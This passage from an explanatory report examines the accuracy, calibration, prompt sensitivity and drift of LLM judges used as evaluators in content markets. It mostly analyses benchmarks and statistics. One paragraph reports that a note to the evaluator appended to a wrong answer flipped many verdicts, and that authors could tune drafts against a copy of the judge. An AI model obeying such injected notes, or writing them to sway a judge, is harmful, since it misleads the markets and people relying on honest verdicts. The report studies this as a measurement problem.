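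Norman and colleagues also turned off or reduced the reasoning that most of the newer models do before answering, partly to keep the comparison even. Later tests suggest limiting reasoning matters a great deal for some models.

### Results on newer models

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compares four judges built on chatbots with 14 "decision models" (including Jev 1.14), which return a probability without writing any text. RewardBench 2 is harder than the original because the judge has to find the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25%. Its subjects include factuality, mathematics, safety and precise instruction-following, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). All figures except those in the last column are percentages correct.

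| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 | MT-Bench | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 94.7 | 88.5 | not tested | 0.087 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 93.1 | 87.8 | not tested | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4 | 82.7 | 83.1 | 0.075 |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3 | 81.7 | 83.7 | 0.019 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1 | 76.2 | 82.6 | 0.056 |

Reasoning raises GPT-5.6's score on JudgeBench by about nine points. MT-Bench again shows little difference between judges, since Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 without reasoning are half a point apart there and 14 points apart on JudgeBench. These are single runs on small samples (350 pairs for JudgeBench and 300 items for RewardBench 2), so the gap between the two reasoning judges is well within sampling error.

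Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. The older Haiku 4.5 scored 83.1% on JudgeBench in Norman and colleagues' test, 13 points above the newer Haiku 5.5 in Subramanian's. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so the gap probably comes from the set-up. Norman and colleagues recorded written reasons with the verdicts, whereas Subramanian's judges could output only a verdict and a probability.

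Calibration error, shown in the last column, may matter as much as the other measures when an agent controls money. It is the average gap between a judge's stated confidence and how often it is right. Opus 5.5 was the most accurate judge in the study but the worst calibrated of the four chatbots, with an error of 8.7 percentage points. With an error that large, a bet that looks barely worth making can lose money on average.

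Subramanian then gave the decision models a short reference answer, written by GPT-5.6, for each question. Eleven of the 14 rose to between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, statistically level with the two reasoning judges. So JudgeBench scores depend a lot on whether the judge can work out the answer itself. Even cheap models can easily compare a claim with a known answer, but an agent judging whether the council voted to close the bridge won't be given one.

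High scores on one test don't always carry over to other material. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that the newest models are more accurate than open-weight ones on RewardBench, but that their advantage largely disappears on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of human preferences about safety.

### Fact-checking

Fact-checking tests come closer to the work of an agent evaluator, and the best scores are high. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system that checks scientific claims by combining several models. The system scored 96.2% on a competition's development set with GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 included, and it came first or joint first in all four categories of the blind official test. However, the competition measured accuracy on pairs of claims, and the system used the pairing as a clue, which it couldn't do with a single post in a news feed.

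A right verdict can also rest on poor reasoning. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compares the reasoning of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B with that of human fact-checkers. On a small set of claims from outside the original benchmark, all three models recognised most as incorrect. GPT-5's reasoning matched the humans' in 64.7% of cases, Opus 4.7's in 27.8% and Qwen3-32B's in 11.8%. Truth Post requires a ground for each challenge, so a challenger that reasons poorly could lose a case there even if its verdict was right.

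### What a flag is worth

In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, the judge that is right 90% of the time flags 45 false posts and 95 true ones, so only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are correct. As with the false alarms in the previous section, this happens because true posts outnumber false ones, here by 19 to 1.

Suppose an agent challenges everything this judge flags, and the arbiter is always right. On Polymarket's terms, where a disputer wins $375 or loses $750, the agent makes $16,875 on the 45 false posts and loses $71,250 on the 95 true ones. On the Truth Post figures from the first section, a winning challenge earns $362 and a losing one costs $138, so the agent makes about $3,200 overall, even though about two-thirds of its challenges are against true posts, and their authors have to go through a dispute.

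The share of posts that are false matters as much as the judge's accuracy. The table's last column shows how accurate a judge must be, on true and false posts alike, for two-thirds of its flags to be correct, which is roughly the rate a Polymarket disputer needs.

| Share of posts that are false | Flags that are correct, with a 90% judge | Accuracy needed for two-thirds of flags to be correct |
|---|---|---|
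| 1% | 8% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 32% | 97.4% |
| 20% | 69% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 90% | 66.7% |

Most of the benchmarks above resemble the bottom row. In a JudgeBench pair, exactly one of the two answers is wrong, and the judge only has to identify it. An agent evaluator usually sees one post at a time, and most posts may well be true. Real figures exist for one kind of content, summaries of a supplied document. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard by the company Vectara on which the newest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on this task. If a judge is right 90% of the time, between 38% and 68% of its flags on such summaries would be correct.

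A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. Dev and colleagues edited records of AI agents at work so that 16 broke a set of rules and 16 complied. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the violations and passed 15 of the compliant records, while Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 and passed 12. Both were right on 26 of 32, or 81%. If each model's error rates held for our 1,000 posts, about 37% of Opus's flags would be correct, compared with 16% of Gemini's. Sixteen cases of each kind are far too few to rank the two models, but the results show why a developer should ask for both the rate of missed violations and the rate of false flags.

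If the judge reports a graded confidence, the agent can challenge only the strongest cases it flags, which is the best reply to the base-rate problem. But the confidence figures must be accurate at the base rate the agent will face, and the calibration errors in the previous table come from pairs, where the odds start out even. A judge that is well calibrated on pairs could be badly overconfident when it flags posts as false in a feed where only one in 20 is.

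### Correcting the total

Known error rates can repair one thing, the estimate of how many posts are false. Taken at face value, the judge's 140 flags suggest that 14% of posts are false, when the real share is 5%. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of false posts that the judge flags, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the share of true posts that it flags. Then

share of posts that are false = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

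With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, this gives (0.14 − 0.10)/0.80, which is 5%.

TPR and FPR have to be estimated from a limited number of human labels, and the formula is sensitive to errors in those estimates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called constrained maximum likelihood. It uses a small set of cases that both people and the judge have labelled, and a much larger set that only the judge has labelled. From the small set, it works out a plausible range for TPR and another for FPR. For example, if the judge flagged 18 of 20 posts that people had marked as false, its TPR would have to lie between about 0.78 and 0.94. The method then searches for the failure rate, TPR and FPR that together make all the observed labels most likely, while keeping TPR and FPR within their ranges.

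The constraint introduces a small bias but makes the estimate vary less, especially when human labels are scarce. On two datasets of toxic and unsafe text, it reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. A version that groups cases by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates for each group reduced mean squared error by up to about 30%. These improvements usefully reduce the amount of human labelling needed, though the main experiments used older Llama models as judges.

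Shen and colleagues also show that when failures are rare, an error in the assumed FPR distorts the corrected estimate much more than an equal error in the assumed TPR. In our example, if we assume the judge flags 10% of true posts but it really flags 12%, the corrected estimate rises from 5% to 7.4%. If we assume it catches 90% of false posts but it really catches 88%, the estimate falls only to 4.9%.

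A judge's error rates measured on one author's work may be wrong for another's. Li tested fixed judges on the output of successive versions of coding agents, using the code's own tests as the reference. The judges accepted patches that had failed those tests more often when the agent was more capable. When Li corrected the judges' scores for a new version using error rates measured on the old one, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 percentage points without the correction to 19.5 with it. This is a single-author preprint about code, but the concern also applies to content, where a judge's error rates on clumsy falsehoods may be a poor guide to its error rates on well-made ones.

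Even a perfect correction doesn't change any individual verdict. The operator of a market learns that about 50 of the 1,000 posts are false, which would help in setting bonds or deciding how much checking to pay for, but not which of the 140 flagged posts are false or which 5 false posts the judge missed. A challenger can use the base rate to read a flag as "32% likely to be false" instead of "false". The correction is less useful to an arbiter, which has to rule on one post at a time and makes the wrong party lose its stake when it errs.

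### Conditions missing from the tests

None of the judges in these studies gained or lost money from their verdicts, and standard scores count a missed falsehood and a false alarm as equally bad. On Truth Post and Polymarket, the two mistakes cost different amounts, so the model with the best benchmark score won't necessarily earn the most or do the least harm to honest authors.

Most of the tests also don't require the judge to find evidence. *GauntletScore*, for instance, uses a benchmark that supplies a document to check each claim against. An agent that reads about the bridge has to find the council's minutes first, and it may instead find three websites that have copied the false report. Tests that supply the documents don't measure how often that happens.

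The people and models that wrote the test material also usually didn't know which judge they had to get past. An author with $400 at stake could try several drafts on a copy of the judge and post the one it accepts. Subramanian did test a crude attack, a note to the evaluator added to the end of the wrong answer. It reversed at most 2.3% of the four chatbots' correct verdicts, but 49% of the worst decision model's. A determined author would use better attacks and make more than one attempt.

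Finally, some of the labels are doubtful. *CAAFC* (2026), which describes an automated fact-checker, reports 49 claims labelled true that all three of its models called false, and attributes this to labels that don't match the supplied evidence. That may be right, but different models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove it. *SciTrue*'s audit also attributes most of its remaining errors to the benchmark. Wrong labels become a serious problem when scores are above 90%. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a judge that makes no mistakes scores 95%, and one that makes the same mistakes as the labellers can score higher.

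## How verdicts change with the wording of the prompt

Each accuracy score in the previous section comes from a judge given one prompt. Another developer would have worded the prompt differently and might have got different verdicts on the same cases. Researchers test this by holding the content fixed, changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the phrasing of the question or the order of two answers, and counting how many verdicts change. Researchers can do this without knowing the correct verdicts, so the count measures reliability rather than validity.

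### Separating wording from noise

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 models as judges on 880 items, each under two wordings. In one pair, the first prompt asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the second whether it is "accurate", and both require a yes or no. Models also change their answers when the prompt stays the same, so each judge received each item four times, twice under each wording. The effect of rewording is the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts minus its agreement across the two wordings. For example, if a judge agrees with itself 97% of the time on identical prompts and 92% of the time across wordings, the effect is five percentage points.

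Rewording the prompt lowered agreement on all four tasks. The largest drop, about three times the next largest, came when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Verdicts were steadier when judges chose between two options or answered yes or no. Larger models weren't reliably more stable than smaller ones in the same family.

The subtraction can mislead when a judge often disagrees with itself. One judge looked less sensitive to wording inside an agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools and take several steps, because its verdicts there were already so inconsistent that rewording could add little further disagreement. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results for judges that give the same verdict on a repeated prompt less than 90% of the time. They also withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one of its prompts had swapped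 the meaning of yes and no, so a judge that answered both wordings correctly looked unstable.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with five wordings of each prompt. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. Agreement was 0.89 across five runs of an identical prompt. Across the five wordings, the average in the paper's results table is 0.40, although its text gives 0.24. Ten people given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

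Kappa varied widely by task. It was 0.69 when the models rated whether supplied evidence supported an answer, 0.47 when they compared an answer with a reference, and 0.26 when they judged the overall quality of a dialogue. An agent's verdicts should therefore be steadier when it checks whether the council's minutes support an article than when it judges whether the article is good.

### Notes that favour one answer

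Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied judges of computer code. Their benchmark has 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, and the judge has to pick the one correct answer in each pair. In most conditions, they added a one-sentence note about each answer without changing the code. Depending on the condition, the note on the first answer said, for example, that the answer followed an expert handbook, was a refined revision, had a confident tone, or was long and detailed. They ran every pair in both orders, so the first answer was correct in one run and wrong in the other.

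The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on code-generation tasks for two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B.

| Note on the first answer | Qwen3-4B, first correct | Qwen3-4B, second correct | Coder-3B, first correct | Coder-3B, second correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 75.4 | 61.0 | 44.3 |
| Authority | 71.7 | 71.7 | 78.1 | 23.9 |
| Refined | 76.7 | 65.5 | 86.9 | 16.8 |
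| Confident tone | 76.4 | 66.9 | 92.6 | 8.4 |
| Long and detailed | 57.6 | 80.2 | 30.4 | 72.1 |

Even without a note, the order of the answers affects the verdict. Qwen3-4B leans towards the second answer and Coder-3B towards the first. With the confident-tone note, Coder-3B picks the first answer about 92% of the time, whether or not it is correct. But Coder-3B can barely judge the answers without the note. Averaged over both orders, it scores 53%, and guessing would score 50%.

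Qwen3-4B's results are more worrying in one respect, because a developer who tracked only average accuracy would see no problem. Its accuracy, averaged over both orders, is between 71% and 72% with no note and with each of the authority, refined and confident-tone notes. The notes changed which cases it got wrong but left the number of errors about the same. Anyone able to attach such a note to their own answer would still benefit.

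The note about length made both models less likely to pick the answer, although earlier research found that judges favour longer answers. The note only described the answer as long, which may explain the difference.

The paper also reports scores for an unspecified version of GPT, tested only with the correct answer first. On code generation, all 12 of GPT's overall scores (one without a note and 11 with different notes) are exactly 12.48 points above Qwen3-4B's. The gap is always 8.50 points on code repair and 19.03 on writing tests. Separate evaluations of two models would not produce the same gap to the second decimal place in every condition, so the GPT scores need an explanation before anyone relies on them. The study's usable evidence therefore comes from two small models, and stronger judges may well be harder to sway.

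### Verdicts that never arrive

The scores in the table count only the cases in which the judge gave a verdict. Coder-3B gave one 99% of the time, but Qwen3-4B only 44%. In many of the rest, Qwen3-4B kept writing until it ran out of space, or started solving the programming problem itself. On code generation it gave a verdict in 49% of cases and a correct one in only about 35%. If the cases without a verdict tended to be harder, its score also overstates how accurate it would be across all cases.

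Commercial models can also produce invalid outputs. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, found that 82% of Claude Haiku's outputs on JudgeBench were invalid in their set-up. Bellibatlu and colleagues count refusals separately from garbled output. This seems wise, because a model that refuses to discuss a subject could leave every false claim about it unchecked.

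When an agent returns no verdict, the effect depends on its role. A buyer does not buy, a challenger may miss the dispute window, and an arbiter leaves everyone's money locked up. Developers should therefore report how often the agent gives a verdict alongside its accuracy, and decide in advance what the system does when there is none.

### Changing the form of the content

The studies above changed the instructions or added notes. Dev and colleagues wrote software, the Judge Reliability Harness, that rewrites the content itself. It can change the layout (blank lines, spacing or indentation), paraphrase the text, lengthen or shorten it, or reverse its meaning to check that the judge detects it. It also submits unchanged copies. They tested four judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) on student essays marked from 1 to 6 (Persuade) and on two sets of responses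 with yes-or-no safety labels (HarmBench and FORTRESS). The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the expected label, averaged over the judges.

| Version of the content | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copies | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Layout changed (three tests) | 35.0 to 52.5 | 50.0 to 61.7 | 72.5 to 82.5 |
| Paraphrased | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Made longer | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |

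Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes harm judges' performance more than paraphrasing does. The HarmBench results support this, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing did more harm. On Persuade, the judges matched the official marks for only 37.5% of the unchanged copies, so their low scores after layout changes mostly reflect disagreement with those marks. Most tests used only about ten items, so one item moves a judge's score by about ten points.

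Llama had the highest average on the two safety sets and Gemini had the highest on the essays, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 came last on the essays and HarmBench. Llama also cost about a twentieth as much as Sonnet per point of accuracy. The samples are too small to rank the models, but they don't suggest that the most expensive judge is the most consistent.

### Stable verdicts and good decisions

A judge can become more repeatable while its verdicts depend more on the prompt. To show this, Feng and colleagues take two verdicts by one judge on the same item, each under a randomly chosen prompt and order, and split the chance that they differ into four parts:

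total disagreement = wording + order + interaction + randomness

The wording effect is how much the judge's mix of verdicts changes from one prompt to another, and the order effect is how much it changes when the two answers swap places. An interaction means that the order effect depends on the prompt. Randomness is the chance that two calls with the same prompt and order give different verdicts.

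Suppose two judges each choose answer A half the time. The first chooses at random on every call, while the second always chooses A under half the prompts and always chooses B under the rest. Both have a total disagreement of 0.5, but it comes entirely from randomness in the first judge and entirely from wording in the second. Repeating one prompt would reveal the first judge's inconsistency but not the second's.

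Feng and colleagues then lowered the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to 0. For Qwen3.6-27B, the variation due to randomness fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but the variation due to wording rose nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. At temperature 0, a prompt that used to produce A 60% of the time may produce it every time, and one that leaned slightly towards B may always produce B. The variation due to wording rose less for Gemma, the other model they tested this way.

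Subasic and colleagues ran their judges at almost zero temperature, where wording may matter most. Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem, though, because at 0.7, repeating an identical prompt gave a kappa of only 0.39, about the same as changing the wording at near-zero temperature.

Feng and colleagues had Qwen vote four times on each item, once for each combination of two prompts and two answer orders. The system abstained if no answer won. Lowering the temperature raised the share of 2–2 ties between the answers from 19% to 39%. Five sets of votes at zero temperature produced 929 such ties, and in 905 of them Qwen had chosen the first-listed answer all four times.

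Lower temperature reduced wrong decisions by 12.8 percentage points and raised abstentions by 14.7, so correct decisions fell slightly. Whether this is an improvement depends on what an abstention costs:

expected cost = chance of a wrong decision + c × chance of abstaining

Suppose a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1 and an abstention as a loss of c. On the best estimates, lowering the temperature is worthwhile if c is below 0.87, but the data clearly support this only when c is below about 0.17. A challenger that abstains gives up only a possible profit, so its c may be low. An arbiter can't abstain if it has the final word. If it settled ties with a coin toss, the estimated effect on accuracy would change from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 8.0, although neither figure is clearly different from zero.

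### When a small shift changes the action

An agent with money acts on a probability, so a change in wording matters when it moves that probability across a threshold. On the earlier terms with a $100 counter-stake, the agent buys above 0.68 and challenges below about 0.44. If a new wording lowers every stated probability by 0.05, the agent stops buying where it had stated 0.68 to 0.73 and starts challenging where it had stated about 0.44 to 0.49.

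| Original probability | Probability after rewording | Original action | Action after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | Buy | Buy |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | Buy | Pass |
| 0.56 | 0.51 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.46 | 0.41 | Pass | Challenge |

If 0.46 was the right figure, the agent now makes a challenge that loses $3.60 on average. The average loss is small because the two actions are worth almost the same near the threshold. But the agent has put $100 at risk, and an author whose article may well be true has to go through a dispute. The error also doesn't average out across articles, because the same prompt pushes every borderline case in the same direction.

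*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two equivalent prompts on ten questions with two older OpenAI models, running each combination 20 times. The majority verdict changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 model-question pairs, and the second prompt added the most inconsistency on questions that were already borderline.

Counting changed verdicts also misses shifts in probability that would matter to an agent. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard looked at the probability Coder-3B gave to its choice on two programming problems. On the easy one, a confident-tone note on the wrong answer cut the probability of the correct answer from 0.977 to 0.594. The verdict stayed the same, so the usual count would show no effect, but an agent using those probabilities on the terms above would have switched from buying to not buying.

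### What the remedies gain and cost

Judging each pair of answers in both orders stops a preference for one position from deciding the result, but it doubles the number of calls and often replaces a biased verdict with a tie. An agent judging a single article has no second answer to swap, although it could shuffle the sources it reads.

Subasic and colleagues averaged the scores from five differently worded prompts on three datasets, which raised the correlation with human scores from between 0.42 and 0.49 to about 0.54 or 0.55. That is a useful gain, but it requires five times as many calls, which costs more. They didn't compare it with five calls using one prompt, so some of the gain may come from repetition. They report higher correlations, up to 0.63, when they keep only the items on which more than half of the prompts agree. This leaves out the difficult cases, and on tasks with graded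 scores, 41% of items had no such majority.

To save money, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict when the first verdict would match the majority. They estimated that this cuts the average number of calls per item from five to two. Their calculation assumes that the classifier skips the extra calls on 69% of all items, but 69% is its success rate on stable items only. On graded tasks, 44% of first verdicts matched the majority. That figure and the classifier's reported error rates give an average of about three calls.

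Feng and colleagues' results are less favourable to voting. They compared one call with the four-call vote in eight settings on 120 new items. Always using one call came within 0.9 percentage points of a strategy they had chosen for each setting from earlier measurements, while always voting fell 3.4 points short of it. Voting did worse partly because some settings counted a tie as a failure. For a buyer or challenger that can abstain, voting is more useful than this accuracy figure suggests.

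A fixed rubric, a written list of criteria used in every case, adds no model calls. Judges were steadier on tasks with concrete criteria, so a rubric could help. Feng and colleagues tested Qwen on 152 items, using rubrics in place of plain rewordings. On items where the switch made order matter more, ties also tended to become more common (a correlation of 0.46). In the same comparison, worked examples nearly eliminated the effect of wording, but they raised the effect of order from 0.098 to 0.167, and ties rose from 28% to 37%. Another limit of freezing the prompt is that it makes the operator's wording permanent even if that wording is a poor choice.

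Forcing the model to answer in a set format should result in fewer missing verdicts, though these studies don't measure how many fewer. The format can also introduce errors. Dev and colleagues dropped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from one test because its structured score often contradicted its written reasoning. A format with no room for reasoning may also lower accuracy, judging by the differences between set-ups in the previous section.

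### What the author controls

The operator writes the prompt, but the author supplies much of what the judge reads, including the article's tone, length, layout, appeals to authority and claims about who has checked it. An author may trigger a judge's bias by accident, but a dishonest one can look for a presentation the judge favours and use it every time.

Swapping the order and averaging over prompts do little to limit the author's influence on the judge, because the author's text goes into every call. Giving the judge only the extracted claims, in a uniform layout and alongside independently gathered evidence, would remove some of that influence, but none of these experiments tested this defence.

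It is also unclear how far the results from *Bias in the Loop* apply to claims that authors make about their own work. The paper's list of prompts puts the notes in the judge's instructions, while its template puts them at the start of each answer. A note from the judge's operator deserves more trust than an author's self-praise, so the effects could be smaller for authors. But even a small effect may be enough. On the terms above, if the agent gives a false article a 0.41 probability of being true, raising that by 0.03 is enough to prevent a challenge.

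## How verdicts change when the model or the criteria change

The experiments in the previous section changed the prompt but kept the model fixed. An agent evaluator that runs for a year can also have judge drift, where its verdicts on the same content, or its error rate, change over time.

Verdicts can drift for three reasons. The provider can replace or alter the model. The operator can revise the criteria after seeing cases that the old ones handled badly. The content can also change, partly because authors learn what the judge lets through. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) makes a similar distinction and notes that a product can start behaving differently without any change to its own code.

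### New versions of the model

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared eight judges from two model families. The four Qwen3 judges range from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The four MiniMax judges, M2 to M2.7, are successive releases. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges. The last column includes two reference judges that the researchers added from other companies.

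| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (pairs built to mislead the judge) | 46.3 | 67.8 | 90.0 |
| PandaLM (human preferences) | 77.9 | 76.9 | 85.7 |
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 62.5 | 68.8 | 74.2 |
| Judge's Verdict (graded technical answers) | 59.5 | 53.0 | 68.0 |

Larger size helped mainly among the smallest models. Of 18 steps between neighbouring models, only the step from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters made a statistically significant difference, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 points.

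Newer releases were not better on every measure. M2.7, the newest MiniMax model, had the highest accuracy of any judge on PandaLM. But when the researchers swapped the order of the answers on LLMBar, M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts, the highest rate in its series. The lowest was 11.7%, a difference of about 13 pairs out of 419, which could easily be chance. All four MiniMax releases changed far fewer verdicts than the smallest Qwen3 judge, which changed 32%. Harmless padding that made an answer longer also biased their verdicts less, with a score of about 0.13 compared with 0.55 for the Qwen3 judge.

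As in some of the prompt tests, the accuracy figures leave out verdicts that the software couldn't read. In another experiment, pairs of judges debated each case, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points. However, the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't record how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

Other version changes have moved verdicts much further. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave old and new models the same instructions and the same submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference that had not yet announced its decisions. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave accepting scores to 62% of 183 randomly drawn papers, while Opus 5.5, released in September, gave them to 10%. All 95 papers whose verdicts changed went from accept to reject. Human reviewers gave accepting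 scores in about 24% of all first-round reviews, so the old version was probably too lenient and the new one too strict. In a smaller test, telling both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of papers didn't close the gap.

Part of the reason is that Opus 5.5 found more weaknesses, a median of 27 per paper compared with 12 for the old version. Another model checked the weaknesses listed for 30 of the papers and judged that the text supported 83% of the new version's and 87% of the old version's.

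A newer judge can be stricter or more lenient than the model it replaces. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five older models with their successors on Portuguese school essays and found three successors stricter and two more lenient. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), three pairs of open-weight models scored machine-learning research proposals.

| Study | Version change | Material | Effect of the newer version |
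|---|---|---|---|
| Guo | Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | 183 papers | Accepting scores fell from 62% to 10% |
| Guo | Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 papers | Accepting scores fell from 68% to 15% |
| Sunkavalli | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 977 essays | Average score fell by 133 points out of 1,000 |
| Sunkavalli | Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 977 essays | Average score rose by 125 points |
| Zhang and Yang | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 220 proposals | Scores rose by a third of a standard deviation |
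| Zhang and Yang | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 300 proposals | 93% of scores were identical |

Zhang and Yang argue that the right fix depends on how the scores changed. If every score shifts by the same amount, the operator can adjust the thresholds. If the new version ranks items in a different order, adjusting the old scores won't reproduce its verdicts, so the new version has to judge everything again. If nearly every item gets the same score, as with Mistral, the operator shouldn't use the new version for that task. Mistral still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, so someone who read only those reasons would have missed the fault.

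In Guo's study, the change affected rankings less than it affected thresholds. The two Opus versions' rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73. But an agent evaluator acts on thresholds, and a change in the arbiter's strictness can make dishonest challenges profitable. Under the earlier terms with a $25 counter-stake, if a new version wrongly upholds 30% of challenges to true articles, up from 10%, someone who challenges an article they know is true makes $7.50 on average instead of losing $17.50.

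### One judge over several months

These comparisons show what happens when an operator switches versions, but few researchers have tested whether a deployed judge stays the same from month to month under the same version name. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) says this question has only recently begun to get systematic attention. It cites earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who found large changes in ChatGPT's accuracy and style with no change in the version name.

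*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared one hosted model's answers in June and August, requesting the same fixed version both times. By August, one component of the model's bias had halved, a related one had not changed, and the model had begun refusing two questions. The study concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because a provider can change the software that runs a model without changing the model. The results show that requesting the same version doesn't guarantee the same behavior, but they cover only two dates and one set of moral questions, so they don't show how often a judge of factual claims would drift.

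### Criteria that change as cases come in

The term "criteria drift" comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built a tool that suggests criteria for judging LLM output and then picks automated checks that match the user's own grades. They watched nine industry practitioners use it on a task that extracts names from 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two participants had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of them were. Another said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

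This was a small study, and it observed people rather than models. An LLM judge with a fixed prompt won't rewrite its own criteria, but its operator might. The operator might also add past rulings to the prompt as examples, as two participants wanted to do. Each new example could then shift the criteria the judge applies, even if the written rules stayed the same.

Later research suggests that changing the criteria can matter more than changing the model. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) kept the same Gemini model but told it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. On a scale from 0 to 1, this lowered average scores by up to 0.15 on one dataset and 0.23 on another. Switching to a different Gemini version raised them by no more than about 0.07.

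Most studies of drift since 2024 hold the human labels fixed and measure how far the judge moves from them. That assumes the people who wrote the labels would still agree with them. Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study often didn't, and some went back and changed their earlier grades. A market can't easily change its verdicts once it has paid out, so the fairest approach is probably to apply revised criteria only to content posted after the revision. Old errors would stand, but nobody would lose a stake under a rule that didn't exist when they posted.

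### Content that changes

An unchanged judge can also become less accurate when the mix of articles changes. Suppose it catches 95% of crude falsehoods and 70% of subtle ones. If 80% of false articles are crude and the rest are subtle, it catches 90% of them overall. Writers who submit crude falsehoods lose their bonds, and then either leave or write subtler ones. Once 80% of false articles are subtle, the same judge catches only 75% of all false articles.

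Guo has some evidence that AI judges rate newer material differently. On 1,000 random submissions, two GPT models ranked papers first posted from July 2026 onwards about five percentile points higher than earlier papers with the same human ratings. This could be because authors are getting better at writing papers that models rank highly, or because the earlier papers include more resubmissions that had already been rejected elsewhere.

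### Checking a judge against labelled items

An operator can check whether the judge itself has changed by keeping a fixed set of human-labeled items and having the judge score them again at intervals. Because the items and labels stay the same, any change in its scores beyond chance must come from the judge.

Small changes take a lot of items to detect. Suppose a judge has been right 90% of the time, and the operator wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 85%, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The number of items needed is

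n = [(1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 315

Here 1.96 reflects the false-alarm rate and 0.84 the chance of detection. The formula assumes the original 90% is known exactly. If the operator has to estimate it from a separate sample of the same size, each sample needs about 685 items. Comparing the old and new verdicts on the same items can reduce the number of items needed. If 5% of verdicts go from right to wrong and none improve, about 155 items are enough. If 10% get worse and 5% improve, the operator needs about 470.

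The mix of true and false items matters too. If only 5% of the 315 items are false, the set contains about 16 falsehoods. The share of them that the judge catches could drop from 90% to 50%, and its overall accuracy would fall by only two percentage points. To monitor missed falsehoods and false alarms equally well, the operator needs about 315 false items and 315 true ones.

Graded scores can reveal a change in strictness with far fewer items. Sunkavalli estimates that re-scoring 20 essays would detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but the smallest change would need about 100 essays. Correcting for the change is harder. One judge still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark after adjustment using 100 human-scored essays.

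The 5% false-alarm rate holds only for a single planned test. When Li ran an ordinary test after every new observation, it gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative is a monitor that starts with an imaginary $1 and repeatedly bets that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets make nothing on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the operator looks. Li runs one such monitor on the labelled items and another on incoming content. If the monitor on the labelled items raises an alarm first, or soon after the other one, the operator should attribute the change to the judge. If only the monitor on incoming content raises an alarm, the content has probably changed.

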